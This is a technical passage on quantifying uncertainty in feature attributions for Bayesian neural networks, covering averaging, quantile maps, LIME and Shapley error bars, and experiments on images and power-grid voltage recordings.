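apart from noise due to the limited amount of data. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. In their tests on synthetic data with known importances, scoring the ensemble was consistently more accurate for LOCO and for SAGE. For permutation importance, the main error terms cancel and the two approaches are nearly equivalent. The goal in that work is to learn which features matter in the world. Someone who wants to know how far plausible models disagree still needs the separate scores.

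### Logit or probability

The theorem applies to whichever output the maps explain. Averaged maps of the logit explain the average logit, but the predictive distribution averages probabilities, and the two can give quite different results. The five draws for the casting gave defect probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, which average 0.16. Their average logit is $-2.42$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08. The casting would pass at 0.08 but goes to inspection at 0.16, so the averaged logit maps would explain a value that leads to the opposite decision.

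The scale also changes how much the attributions vary between draws. Suppose that covering a dark patch in the photograph lowers the logit for "defective" by exactly 1 in every draw. The patch's attribution is then 1 on the logit scale, with no uncertainty, but on the probability scale the attributions are 0.013, 0.019, 0.031, 0.061 and 0.244. The largest is nearly twenty times the smallest only because the same change in logit moves a probability of 0.60 much further than one of 0.02.

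The probability scale is more informative for a decision. The mean attribution on that scale is 0.073, and occlusion is linear, so covering the patch would lower the averaged probability from 0.16 to 0.087. That is below the inspection threshold of 0.10, so covering this patch alone would change the decision from inspecting the casting to passing it, which nobody could learn from the logit scores.

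Probabilities also have a technical advantage. As Chen and colleagues point out in the Laplace study, an occlusion score on this scale always lies between $-1$ and 1, so its mean and variance exist and error bounds apply. Raw gradients have no such limits. The drawback is that probabilities saturate. If a network gives a probability of 0.9999, a feature can shift the logit by 2 and change the probability by less than 0.001. Logits are therefore better for an engineer who wants to know what evidence the network uses rather than what would change the decision.

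The target class has to stay the same across draws. If we explained whichever class each network gave the higher probability, we would explain "sound" for four of the five, and those four networks' scores for the patch would change sign. The average would be 0.024, which explains neither class. Chen and colleagues explain the true class in their experiments, which is known for test data. In use, one can explain either the class with the highest averaged probability ("sound" for the casting) or the dangerous class, whatever its probability ("defective").

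### Normalising the maps

Software often rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 so that it makes full use of a colour scale. This is harmless for displaying a single map, but if it happens before averaging, it removes the differences in strength between draws. Suppose two networks give three features these scores:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |
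| Network B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0 |
| Average after rescaling each map | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |

None of the features has much effect in network B, but rescaling gives its map as much weight in the average as A's, so feature 2 now ranks first. The divisor also differs from draw to draw, so the operator is no longer linear and the rescaled average no longer explains the averaged prediction.

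Rescaling also distorts the spread. It makes maps of (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.04, 0.02, 0) identical, so the error bar is zero despite a tenfold disagreement about strength.

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) recommends scaling every heatmap to the same total before averaging across explanation methods, on the stated assumption that all the methods are equally good. Some scaling is unavoidable there because the methods use different units. Heatmaps computed with one method for different posterior draws already have the same units.

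In the Laplace study, Chen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each map before averaging. They want to locate a disturbance within a recording, and relative scores may be enough for that. But their error bars describe disagreement about where the evidence lies, not about how strong it is. Dividing all the maps by one shared number is safer. Bykov and colleagues do this for one of their summaries, using the largest score in any draw. In the example above, a shared divisor keeps feature 1 first, with averages of 0.50 and 0.25. Rescaling only the finished average for display is equally safe.

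### How many draws

An average over a limited number of draws from an approximate posterior contains two errors, and Chen and colleagues bound them separately in the general framework. Let $N$ be the number of features, $C$ the length of the range of possible scores, and $\bar\phi_i$ the average score of feature $i$ over $S$ independent draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature satisfies

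$$\big|\bar\phi_i-\mathbb{E}_{P_x}[\phi_i]\big|\le W_1(P_x,Q_x)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2S}}$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the approximate explanation distribution into the ideal one. The square root bounds the sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average for one feature differs from its expectation by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2S\varepsilon^2/C^2}$. Multiplying this bound by $N$ covers all the features at once, and setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root.

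The recordings in that paper have 640 time points. For scores between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, 20 draws give

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1280/0.05)}{40}}=\sqrt{\frac{10.15}{40}}=0.50$$

This guarantee is nearly useless, since it allows an error of half the scale. Reducing the error bound to 0.05 takes about 2,030 draws. Chen and colleagues used 20 draws for dropout and the Laplace approximation, and five networks for the ensemble. With five networks, the bound is 1.01, which exceeds the whole scale. The number of features matters much less than the number of draws, because it appears only inside the logarithm. For a photograph with 50,176 pixels, the bound with 20 draws would be 0.60. All these bounds double for signed scores from $-1$ to 1.

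This bound covers the worst case, in which a feature's scores are 0 in half the draws and 1 in the other half. If the scores at each time point have a standard deviation of 0.1, a normal approximation gives an error over all 640 points of about 0.09 with 20 draws and 0.05 with about 60. Bykov and colleagues found 100 draws sufficient for a rough assessment in their experiments, which fits the normal approximation better than the worst-case bound. Sampling from a single chain requires more draws because successive draws are not independent.

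More draws do not reduce $W_1$. Nobody can compute it for a large network, because that would require the ideal explanation distribution, and good predictions do not guarantee that it is small. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has the output $\max(0,\,wx-1)$ at $x=1$. Raising $w$ from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output only from 0 to 0.01, but raises the gradient with respect to $x$ from 0 to 1.01. A small error in the posterior that moves mass across such a boundary barely affects the predictions but changes the attributions sharply. Chen and colleagues include a separate penalty for these crossings when they relate $W_1$ to the error in the weights.

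An approximate posterior can make the error bars on attributions far too narrow, as it does for the model with two weights and one training case at $(1,1)$. With a baseline of zero, the exact posterior gives each feature's attribution at that input a standard deviation of 0.71 and gives their sum a standard deviation of 0.10. The best mean-field Gaussian gives 0.10 for each attribution and 0.14 for the sum. The average maps are identical, and the standard deviation of the prediction is too large by a factor of only 1.4. But the error bars on the two attributions are seven times too narrow, because the mean-field assumption removes the correlation between the weights that makes the division between the features uncertain. Drawing more samples from the mean-field posterior would not correct this.

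## Summaries of the explanation distribution, and what tests have found

Averaging attributions can hide strong disagreement between posterior draws. Suppose five draws give feature A of a casting attributions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, −0.6 and −0.8, and all five give feature B an attribution of 0.2. Both features have a mean of 0.20, so under the averaging theorem they contribute equally to the averaged prediction. But in three networks A is strong evidence of a defect, in the other two it is strong evidence against a defect, and in none is its attribution near 0.20. The standard deviation is 0.83 for A and 0 for B. This disagreement doesn't affect whether the casting goes to inspection, but an engineer considering redesigning the mould because of feature A needs to know about it.

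### Summaries for each feature

Several other summaries separate the two features, and each answers a different question:

| Summary | Question | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How much does the feature contribute on average? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | How far apart are the draws? | 0.83 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | How large is the disagreement relative to the mean? | 4.1 | 0 |
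| 5% quantile | What score do nearly all draws reach? | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Median | What score do half the draws reach? | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 95% quantile | How high does the score go in at least a few draws? | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of draws above 0.1 | How many draws count the feature as positive evidence? | 60% | 100% |

A quantile map at level $\alpha$ gives each feature the $\lceil\alpha S\rceil$-th smallest of its $S$ scores. Bykov and colleagues call the 5% map the intersection, because a feature scores highly there only if nearly every network relies on it. They call the 95% map the union, because a feature can score highly there if only a few networks rely on it. With 20 draws or fewer, the 5% map shows each feature's lowest score. For an ensemble of five, the 5% and 95% maps show the lowest and highest scores, and the score from a sixth network trained in the same way would fall outside that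 range about a third of the time.

In their general framework, Chen and colleagues define the coefficient of variation as $s_i/(|\bar\phi_i|+\kappa)$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table omits $\kappa$. When the mean is close to zero, the ratio can be huge even if the disagreement is trivial, so it is informative only for features with a noticeable mean score.

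They also define an agreement set, which lists the features that score above a threshold $\delta$ in at least a share $\eta$ of the draws:

$$\Big\{\,i:\ \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\big[\phi_i^{(s)}>\delta\big]\ \ge\ \eta\,\Big\}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the agreement set contains only feature B if $\eta$ is 0.9, and both features if $\eta$ is 0.5. Chen and colleagues did not test agreement sets, but the features that exceed $\delta$ in the intersection map are almost exactly those in the agreement set for $\eta=0.95$, so tests of intersection maps give some idea of how agreement sets would perform.

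Bykov and colleagues draw a related map, UAI+, that colours each pixel by the share of draws in which its score exceeds 5% of the largest score in any draw. (Their printed formula gives the share below the threshold, but their colour scale and results make sense only for the share above it.)

### Groups of similar maps

All of these summaries treat each feature separately, so they can produce maps that match none of the sampled networks. Suppose half the networks classify a casting by its texture alone, with attributions of 1 for texture and 0 for shadows, and the other half classify it by its shadows alone, with the attributions reversed. The intersection map is then 0 for both features and the union map is 1 for both, although every network uses exactly one feature. The means, standard deviations and quantiles would be the same if half the networks used both features and the other half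 used neither, so the two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the networks' complete maps.

Clustering sorts the complete maps into groups of similar ones. The average map of each group can represent one strategy for reaching the prediction, and the group's share of the draws indicates how common that strategy is. Bykov and colleagues use SpRAy, a spectral clustering method designed for comparing explanations of many inputs, to compare explanations of one input under many draws. They found seven groups for a picture of trousers and a small network with dropout.

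In the preprint, Bykov and colleagues concluded that BNNs "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies". In the version published in 2025, they define the method more carefully. They describe clustering as a way of exploring the maps and do not assume that the groups correspond to separate peaks of the posterior.

In the Laplace study, Chen and colleagues drew 500 maps for one voltage recording and divided them into five groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The Gaussian behind these draws has only one peak. The highest scores moved gradually away from the real disturbance from one group to the next, which fits a continuous range of maps better than five separate strategies. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests. If asked for two, it would split scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 at 0.5. Before calling groups strategies, one should check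 that few maps lie between them and that the same groups appear in a fresh set of draws.

### Digits, lung tissue and watermarks

Bykov and colleagues tested the summaries on 10,000 images of handwritten digits placed on random photographic backgrounds. Only the digit matters for the label, so a good explanation should highlight it. Using a variant of LRP, they drew 100 maps per image from an ensemble, a Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout. The ranking score is the AUROC for separating digit pixels from background pixels, which is 0.50 for random guessing. The mass is the share of all positive relevance that lies on the digit, which is 0.25 for random guessing.

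| Map | Ensemble: ranking | Ensemble: mass | Laplace: ranking | Laplace: mass | Dropout: ranking | Dropout: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | – | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection (5%) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union (95%) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

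Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map shows more of what the network has learned about the digit, while the few pixels that remain positive in the intersection map almost certainly belong to the digit. The conclusion about the intersection map holds for the ensemble and for dropout. For the Laplace approximation, however, the intersection map's mass score has a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, nearly the largest possible for a mean of 0.78. The score must therefore have been close to 1 for most images and close to 0 for about a fifth, perhaps because no pixel was positive in enough of the draws.

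The first conclusion is less secure. A ranking score of 0.16 is much worse than guessing, and for each posterior the ranking scores of the intersection and union maps add up to almost exactly 1. This pattern would appear if pixel scores varied more on the digit than on the background. Suppose that pixel scores have a mean of 0 across draws, with a standard deviation of 1 for digit pixels and 0.01 for background pixels. The 95% quantiles are then 1.64 and 0.016, and the 5% quantiles are −1.64 and −0.016. The union map would rank every digit pixel first and the intersection map would rank every digit pixel last, even though the networks disagreed on whether each of those pixels counted for or against the label. A map of the standard deviation would locate the digit equally well.

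The pathology experiment used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A network with dropout classified the test patches as cancerous or not with 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the patches, and Bykov and colleagues measured how well each map ranked the marked cells above the rest of the tissue. The ordinary network's map scored 0.653 and the mean explanation 0.664. The quantile maps' scores rose steadily from 0.596 at the 1% level to 0.720 at the 99% level.

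One suggestion is that doctors could use low quantiles to find the tissue most likely to be cancerous, and high quantiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the main danger. The results partly support the screening use, although greater variability on cancer cells could again explain part of the trend. The use of low quantiles remains untested because the experiment did not measure how much of the highlighted tissue was cancerous. No pathologists tried the maps either.

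The intersection map seems most useful for finding shortcuts. Many of the horse photographs in one public dataset have a photographer's watermark, and earlier work had shown that networks learn to recognise the watermark instead of the horse. Bykov and colleagues found that the watermark stood out in the 5% map, so about 95% of the sampled networks relied on it. They got the same result for Chinese watermarks in ImageNet photographs of cartons and monitors. An engineer might dismiss a watermark highlighted in a single map as noise, but would find that harder to do with an intersection map. Agreement among the networks does not mean their reasoning is sound, since they learned the same shortcut from the same photographs.

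### Power-grid disturbances with known locations

Outside such constructed images, the right explanation is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro in which gradient explanations varied substantially between ensemble members. They also cite work by Clare and colleagues on explanation distributions for ocean predictions. Variation alone does not show which explanations are better. Synthetic voltage recordings allow a comparison because the program that generates them records where each disturbance begins and ends.

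Chen and colleagues' first experiment used 15 types of disturbance and 7,500 test recordings. A small convolutional network classified about 98% of them correctly. The explanations came from occlusion with a window of 60 points, and two measures compared each map with the true location. Relevance mass is the share of all relevance that falls within the disturbance. For overlap, one selects the $L$ highest-scoring points, where $L$ is the true length of the disturbance. If $t$ of them are inside it,

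$$\text{overlap}=\frac{t}{2L-t}$$

If 60 of the top 100 points are inside a disturbance of length 100, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Both measures assume that the network should rely on the disturbed stretch. If it instead compared that stretch with the normal cycles on either side, an accurate explanation would score lower.

Eight of the disturbance types fill almost the whole recording, so nearly any map gets an overlap of 0.997. The table therefore covers the other seven, which include sags, swells (temporary rises in voltage), interruptions and several kinds of very short events.

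| Map | Overlap | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Laplace, mean | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mean | 0.252 | 0.184 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Ensemble, 5% quantile | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| Ensemble, 95% quantile | 0.251 | 0.135 |
| Ensemble, coefficient of variation | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Ensemble, variance | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Averaging the ensemble's maps raised the overlap by 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The interval reflects differences between five test sets, but not the chance that another ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would have produced better or worse maps. Swells, sags and impulsive transients (very brief surges) account for all of the gain. Overlap rose from 0.62 to 0.77 for swells, but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for oscillatory transients (short bursts of rapid oscillation).

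Averaging maps can raise overlap while lowering relevance mass. Suppose a recording has three time points, only the first of which is disturbed, and two networks produce the maps (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1). Each map ranks an undisturbed point first, so both have an overlap of 0. Their average is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), which ranks the disturbed point first and has an overlap of 1. The relevance mass is 0.375 for each map and for the average. If the maps have no negative scores, the relevance mass of their average cannot exceed the highest relevance mass among them. Averaging therefore helps with overlap when the networks make different mistakes, but it does not remove the relevance they assign to undisturbed points.

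The 5% map removes some of it. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks agree on the core of a disturbance and disagree at its edges, so a low quantile keeps the core and suppresses the edges. This raises the relevance mass but reduces overlap, because the selection always takes $L$ points and has to replace the lost edges with points outside the disturbance.

Different summaries were best for different disturbances. The 95% map was best for spikes, with an overlap of 0.21 compared with 0.12 for the mean. For interruptions, the coefficient of variation reached 0.33 and the mean only 0.11. With eight summaries and seven disturbance types, some of these differences will be due to chance. The result for interruptions may also arise because the coefficient of variation divides by the mean score. During an interruption the voltage is close to zero, so if occlusion also sets the covered points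 to zero, it changes very little, which makes the mean score small and the coefficient large.

The choice of explanation method affected the relevance mass far more than the choice of posterior did. With the ensemble fixed, the mean map had a relevance mass of 0.41 using LIME, 0.40 using Grad-CAM and 0.15 using occlusion. The means for the different posteriors ranged only from 0.15 to 0.18.

Chen and colleagues then altered the recordings slightly and compared the ensemble's mean maps before and after. For the seven harder types, when a recording was shifted by four time points and its map shifted back, the correlation with the original map was about 0.82. Changing the amplitude by 5% gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.70. Adding noise lowered the correlation much more, to 0.29 at 30 dB (noise with a thousandth of the signal's power) and 0.11 at 20 dB (a hundredth). At 20 dB, the overlap with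 the real disturbance also fell by 0.10. They do not report how many noisy recordings the ensemble still classified correctly, so the maps may have changed because the predictions did.

### Laplace explanations of a trained classifier

Every version in the first experiment except the Laplace one required training several networks or using dropout. In the later study, Chen and colleagues asked what an operator could add to a classifier already in service. They used a larger network, with 164,464 weights, trained on 11,800 recordings without noise. It classified 99.4% of 3,000 test recordings correctly. One Laplace approximation covered all the weights and ignored their correlations. Three others covered only the 2,064 weights of the last layer, with diagonal, Kronecker-factored or full covariance. With each approximation, they produced 100 occlusion maps per recording.

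The table gives averages over all 15 disturbance types, so the eight easy ones raise every score and narrow the differences between scores. The times are for one explanation on eight processor cores.

| Map | Overlap | Relevance mass | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.677 | 0.641 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 0.676 | 0.639 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble, 5% quantile | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.59 |
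| Full-network Laplace, mean | 0.664 | 0.613 | 27.7 |
| Full-network Laplace, 5% quantile | 0.643 | 0.656 | 27.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace (Kronecker), mean | 0.664 | 0.609 | 0.11 |
| Last-layer Laplace (Kronecker), 5% quantile | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.11 |

The main benefit in the first experiment came from averaging the ensemble's maps, which raised the overlap over all 15 types from 0.651 to 0.671. Here, averaging left the overlap unchanged. The mean maps from the Laplace approximations were worse than the ordinary network's map on both measures. The 5% map again increased relevance mass. For the full-network version, the increase came from swells (from 0.44 to 0.63) and oscillatory transients (from 0.62 to 0.73), while results for sags and interruptions got worse.

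These changes are small compared with the effect of training. Chen and colleagues also trained a network of the same design with dropout. Its ordinary map, computed with dropout switched off, had an overlap of 0.694 and a relevance mass of 0.670, both better than for any of the Laplace summaries. Comparing a summary with one ordinary network is therefore a weak test of whether the summary improves explanations.

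An intersection map can also be empty. For 99 of the 3,000 recordings, the network with dropout left on gave a 5% map that was zero everywhere, because no time point had a positive score in enough of the draws. An empty map is useful to an operator, but Chen and colleagues exclude these maps when they score the method, which may make it look better than it is.

The last-layer versions were about 250 times faster than the full-network version, because the latter requires a derivative through all the layers for every draw and every altered copy of the recording. Fitting the approximation took 36 seconds for the Kronecker-factored last layer and about an hour for the full network. The full-network version moved the scores further from the ordinary map, but there is no evidence that this extra variation was more accurate.

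The full-network version's uncertainty may well be excessive. Its averaged predictions were right 99.4% of the time, yet their mean entropy was 0.716 nats, slightly more than that of a coin toss. The ensemble was about as accurate, with an entropy of 0.021 nats. Chen and colleagues had chosen the prior's width partly to make predictions uncertain on random noise. Choosing the width by the estimated model evidence $p(D)$ instead raised the entropy to 1.209 nats.

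The maps were correspondingly vague. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the 5% and 95% maps of clean recordings averaged 0.83 for the full network and 0.68 for the Kronecker-factored last layer. An operator would learn very little about any single time point from a band that wide. Part of the width comes from rescaling each map separately.

The bands widened with noise, but not in proportion to the loss of accuracy. At 30 dB, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 44%, because its training data contained no noise. The full-network band widened from 0.83 to 0.88 and the last-layer band from 0.68 to 0.80. At 10 dB, accuracy was 15% and the bands reached 0.93 and 0.90. The last-layer band widened more, mainly because it started narrower and had more room to widen.

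Chen and colleagues also checked whether the maps described the classifier itself. They set blocks of the recording to zero, starting with the highest-ranked block in each map, and tracked the predicted probability. If a map is accurate, the probability should fall quickly and the area under its curve should be small. The area was 0.309 for the ordinary map and 0.327 for the full-network 5% map, a statistically significant difference. This test favours the ordinary map because it tracks the probability from the same classifier that produced that map. A test of the mean explanation should track the prediction averaged over all the draws.

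A wide band might still be useful as a warning that a recording is unlike the training data. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured how well different scores separated synthetic recordings from 104 stretches of real measurements from the University of Cádiz power network. The width of the explanation band had an AUROC of 0.54 for the full network, 0.69 for the Kronecker-factored last layer and 0.73 for the ensemble. The entropy of the ordinary network's prediction, which needs no posterior, scored 0.99. On synthetic recordings at 52 Hz instead of 50, the full-network band scored 0.34, so it was usually narrower for the unfamiliar recordings. An operator who wants an alarm for unfamiliar inputs should therefore use the predicted probabilities.

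Chen and colleagues also compared two networks, trained from different random starts, on two real voltage sags. Both networks recognised the sags and gave them the highest relevance. Each network's 5% and 95% maps looked much alike, but one network gave visibly more relevance to the normal cycles than the other did. A Laplace approximation around either network would have missed this difference. However, two recordings are little evidence, and nobody had marked exactly where the sags began and ended.

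## Error bars for LIME, Shapley values and permutation importance

Occlusion gives the same map every time it runs on the same network and input, but LIME's scores vary between runs because it switches off features at random. Shapley values also vary when a program samples the orders in which features are added, and permutation importance depends on the shuffle. If an engineer runs one of these methods once on each network drawn from the posterior, the spread of the scores combines differences between the networks with noise from the explanation method. More computation reduces the noise but not the differences between the networks.

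### Separating explainer noise from model uncertainty

In their general framework, Chen and colleagues separate the two sources with the law of total variance. If $\xi$ stands for the random choices the explanation method makes, the variance of a feature's score in the explanation distribution is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[\phi_i\mid w]\big)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(\phi_i\mid w)\big]}_{\text{explainer}}$$

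Their own LIME experiments measured only the total, as they acknowledge, because they ran LIME once per network. Each run divided a recording into 40 segments and estimated each segment's score from 128 altered copies of the recording, so the noise may have been large.

Measuring the two parts requires at least two runs per network. Suppose we take many posterior draws and run LIME five times on each, with new random choices every time. For one feature, the averages for the draws have a variance of 0.09, and the five runs on the same draw have an average variance of 0.20. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of the noise variance, so the variance due to the model is

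$$0.09-\frac{0.20}{5}=0.05$$

With one run per draw, the total variance would have been $0.05+0.20=0.25$, and 80% of it would have been noise. The estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 20 draws and 0.013 with 100, if the scores are roughly normal. The estimate can be negative, which means the disagreement between networks is too small to distinguish from noise.

If only the mean explanation matters, repeating runs on the same draw is a poor use of computation. Five runs on each of 100 draws give the mean a variance of $0.09/100=0.0009$, while one run on each of 500 draws gives $0.25/500=0.0005$. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Shapley values of random games. Sampling more games reduced the error most, while using more permutations per game was particularly important for estimating the variance.

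The subtraction corrects a variance but not a quantile map. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, the 5% and 95% quantiles lie 0.37 from the mean when only the networks vary, but 0.82 from it with one LIME run per draw. The intersection map would then hide features on which the networks agree. Averaging 40 runs per draw would reduce the distance to 0.39.

Using the same altered inputs for every draw takes less computation and removes much of the noise from comparisons between networks. But all the draws then share any error due to that particular set of inputs, so averaging over more draws doesn't remove it from the mean explanation.

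### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the noise from a single run. LIME already fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, and so does KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, make that regression Bayesian. Let the vector $z$ record which features are on in an altered input, and let $\pi(z)$ be the weight of that input. The assumptions are

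$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right),\qquad \phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

with a weak prior on $\sigma^2$. If the rows of $Z$ are the altered inputs and $\Pi$ is the diagonal matrix of their weights, the posterior over the scores is

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,Z\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\hat\phi,\,\sigma^2V\big),\qquad V=(Z^\top\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^\top\Pi f(Z)$$

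The central estimate $\hat\phi$ equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score for the same altered inputs. The two versions differ only in how they weight those inputs. BayesLIME uses LIME's weights, while BayesSHAP uses the weights that make the regression produce Shapley values.

The network is not random, so $\varepsilon$ represents the misfit between the network and the straight-line approximation. In the earlier example of $f(z_1,z_2)=z_1z_2$, the best linear fit over the four on-off combinations is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2$, which is off by 0.25 at all four. With 100 random altered inputs of equal weight, each score is about $0.5\pm0.1$. With 10,000, it is $0.5\pm0.01$, but the misfit is still 0.25.

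The same calculation shows how many altered inputs a given precision requires. For a 95% interval of $\pm h$, the rule that Slack and colleagues derived is

$$N\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared misfit and $\bar\pi$ the average weight. In the example, $s^2=1/16$ and $\bar\pi=1$, so $\pm0.1$ takes 96 altered inputs. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision they tried, and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default would therefore waste computation on some images and be far too small for others.

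Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 altered inputs and checking how often they contained the score computed from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, the 95% intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP. The lowest figure was for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records. The researchers also report that explanations were on average 53% more stable when the input changed slightly. This improvement probably comes from their sampling scheme, which chooses the altered inputs whose outputs the regression predicts with the least certainty. The error bars cannot be the cause, because the central estimates are the same as in the ordinary methods.

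In the coverage test, the short and long runs used the same trained model. The intervals therefore measure how far the score might move if LIME ran for longer, and they shrink to zero as the number of altered inputs grows. Suppose another, equally plausible posterior draw computes $f(z_1,z_2)=z_1$. Both networks output 1 for the original input, but the second gives the first feature a score of 1 instead of 0.5. After 10,000 altered inputs, BayesLIME's interval for the first network runs from 0.49 to 0.51, which excludes the second network's score.

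BayesLIME is still useful for a BNN because it can replace the repeated runs. If we run it once on each draw, the estimated scores might have a variance of 0.25 across draws, while the average variance from the regressions is 0.20. The difference of 0.05 is due to the model. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the regression variance. If the errors are normal, coverage of 87.9%, as for BayesSHAP on COMPAS, would mean that the regression variance is only about 63% of the true noise variance. We would then subtract 0.125 instead of 0.20 and overstate the model's share by a factor of 2.5.

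### Shapley values of a Gaussian process

For a Gaussian process, the model's share of the uncertainty has an exact formula. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, define the payoff of a set of features $S$ as the average of $f$ when those features keep their values and the others vary as they do in the data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Since $f$ is uncertain, so is every payoff. A Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of payoffs, so the Shapley values are jointly Gaussian, as integrated gradients are. If $v$ lists all $2^d$ payoffs and the matrix $A$ holds the Shapley weights, then

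$$\phi\sim\mathcal{N}\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[v],\;A\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,A^\top\big)$$

This gives the error bar for every feature and the correlations between them. Chau and colleagues estimate the means and covariances of the payoffs by kernel regression, without modelling the distribution of the features.

The variance of a Shapley value measures how uncertain the attribution is. The feature's share of the prediction's variance is a different quantity. It is an uncertainty attribution, like the Shapley values of entropy in the next section. With two features, $\phi_1=\tfrac12v_1+\tfrac12(v_{12}-v_2)$. Suppose the payoff of the empty set is known to be 0 and the other three payoffs each have variance 1. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.6 with $v_{12}$, both Shapley values have a variance of 0.75. Dividing the prediction's variance of 1 between the features by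 the Shapley rule gives each 0.5.

Programs often evaluate only a sample of the feature sets. The exact formula, which Chau and colleagues call GP-SHAP, then needs another term for sampling noise. Their combined method, BayesGP-SHAP, takes this term from BayesSHAP and adds it to the model's part of the variance. The formula computes the model's part directly instead of estimating it from noisy runs, so nothing has to be subtracted.

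They compared the three versions on California house prices, using eight features. BayesSHAP's error bars were about the same width for every feature, while GP-SHAP's varied by feature. More training data and more feature sets generally narrowed the intervals, and sampling uncertainty fell faster than model uncertainty. Eight features form only 256 feature sets, so evaluating all of them leaves no sampling noise. The BayesSHAP formula still gives a positive variance unless the features' effects add up, because it counts the additive model's misfit as noise. Its error bars can therefore be too wide when there are few features.

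For a breast-cancer classifier with 30 features, two measurements had similar average contributions to one prediction, but one contribution was much more uncertain. Including this uncertainty also changed a global ranking of the features by average absolute Shapley value. A normally distributed Shapley value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of 0.80, so a feature can rank highly simply because the model has learned little about it.

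Chau and colleagues warn that their estimators don't apply directly to BNNs, whose explanations are generally not Gaussian. A linearised Laplace approximation is an exception in principle, since its logits form a Gaussian process. For other approximations, one can compute the payoffs for each posterior draw and apply the matrix $A$ to each draw's payoffs.

### Permutation importance for each posterior draw

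Permutation importance also has a posterior distribution, because each draw $w$ has its own average loss $L$ before and after the shuffle:

$$\psi_i(w)=L\big(w;X^{(i\text{ shuffled})}\big)-L(w;X)$$

Repeating the shuffle several times for each draw separates shuffling noise from differences between networks, as in the nested design for LIME. The limited number of test cases adds another error, which more draws or shuffles cannot reduce. Resampling the test cases gives a rough estimate of its size.

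Correlated features distort the scores. Take the linear model of the castings in which the weights of thickness and cooling time each have posterior mean 1 and variance 1, and have a correlation of $-0.95$. Suppose the two features are almost perfectly correlated and each have variance 1. Shuffling a feature with weight $w_i$ then raises the squared-error loss by about $2w_i^2$. A posterior draw with weights of 2 and 0 and a draw with weights of 0 and 2 make nearly the same predictions for real castings, but the importance of thickness is 8 in the first and 0 in the second.

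Over the posterior, the importance of thickness averages 4 with a standard deviation of 4.9, while a network with the average weights would give 2. The posterior average is higher because importance depends on the square of the weight, and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=1^2+1=2$. Shuffling both features together, so that each thickness keeps its cooling time, gives an average of 8.2 with a standard deviation of 2.5. As with local attributions, the data determine the importance of the pair much better than that of either feature.

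Shuffling one of two correlated features also creates impossible castings, such as very thick ones that cooled in seconds. Part of the spread in importance can come from differences between the draws' predictions for these castings.

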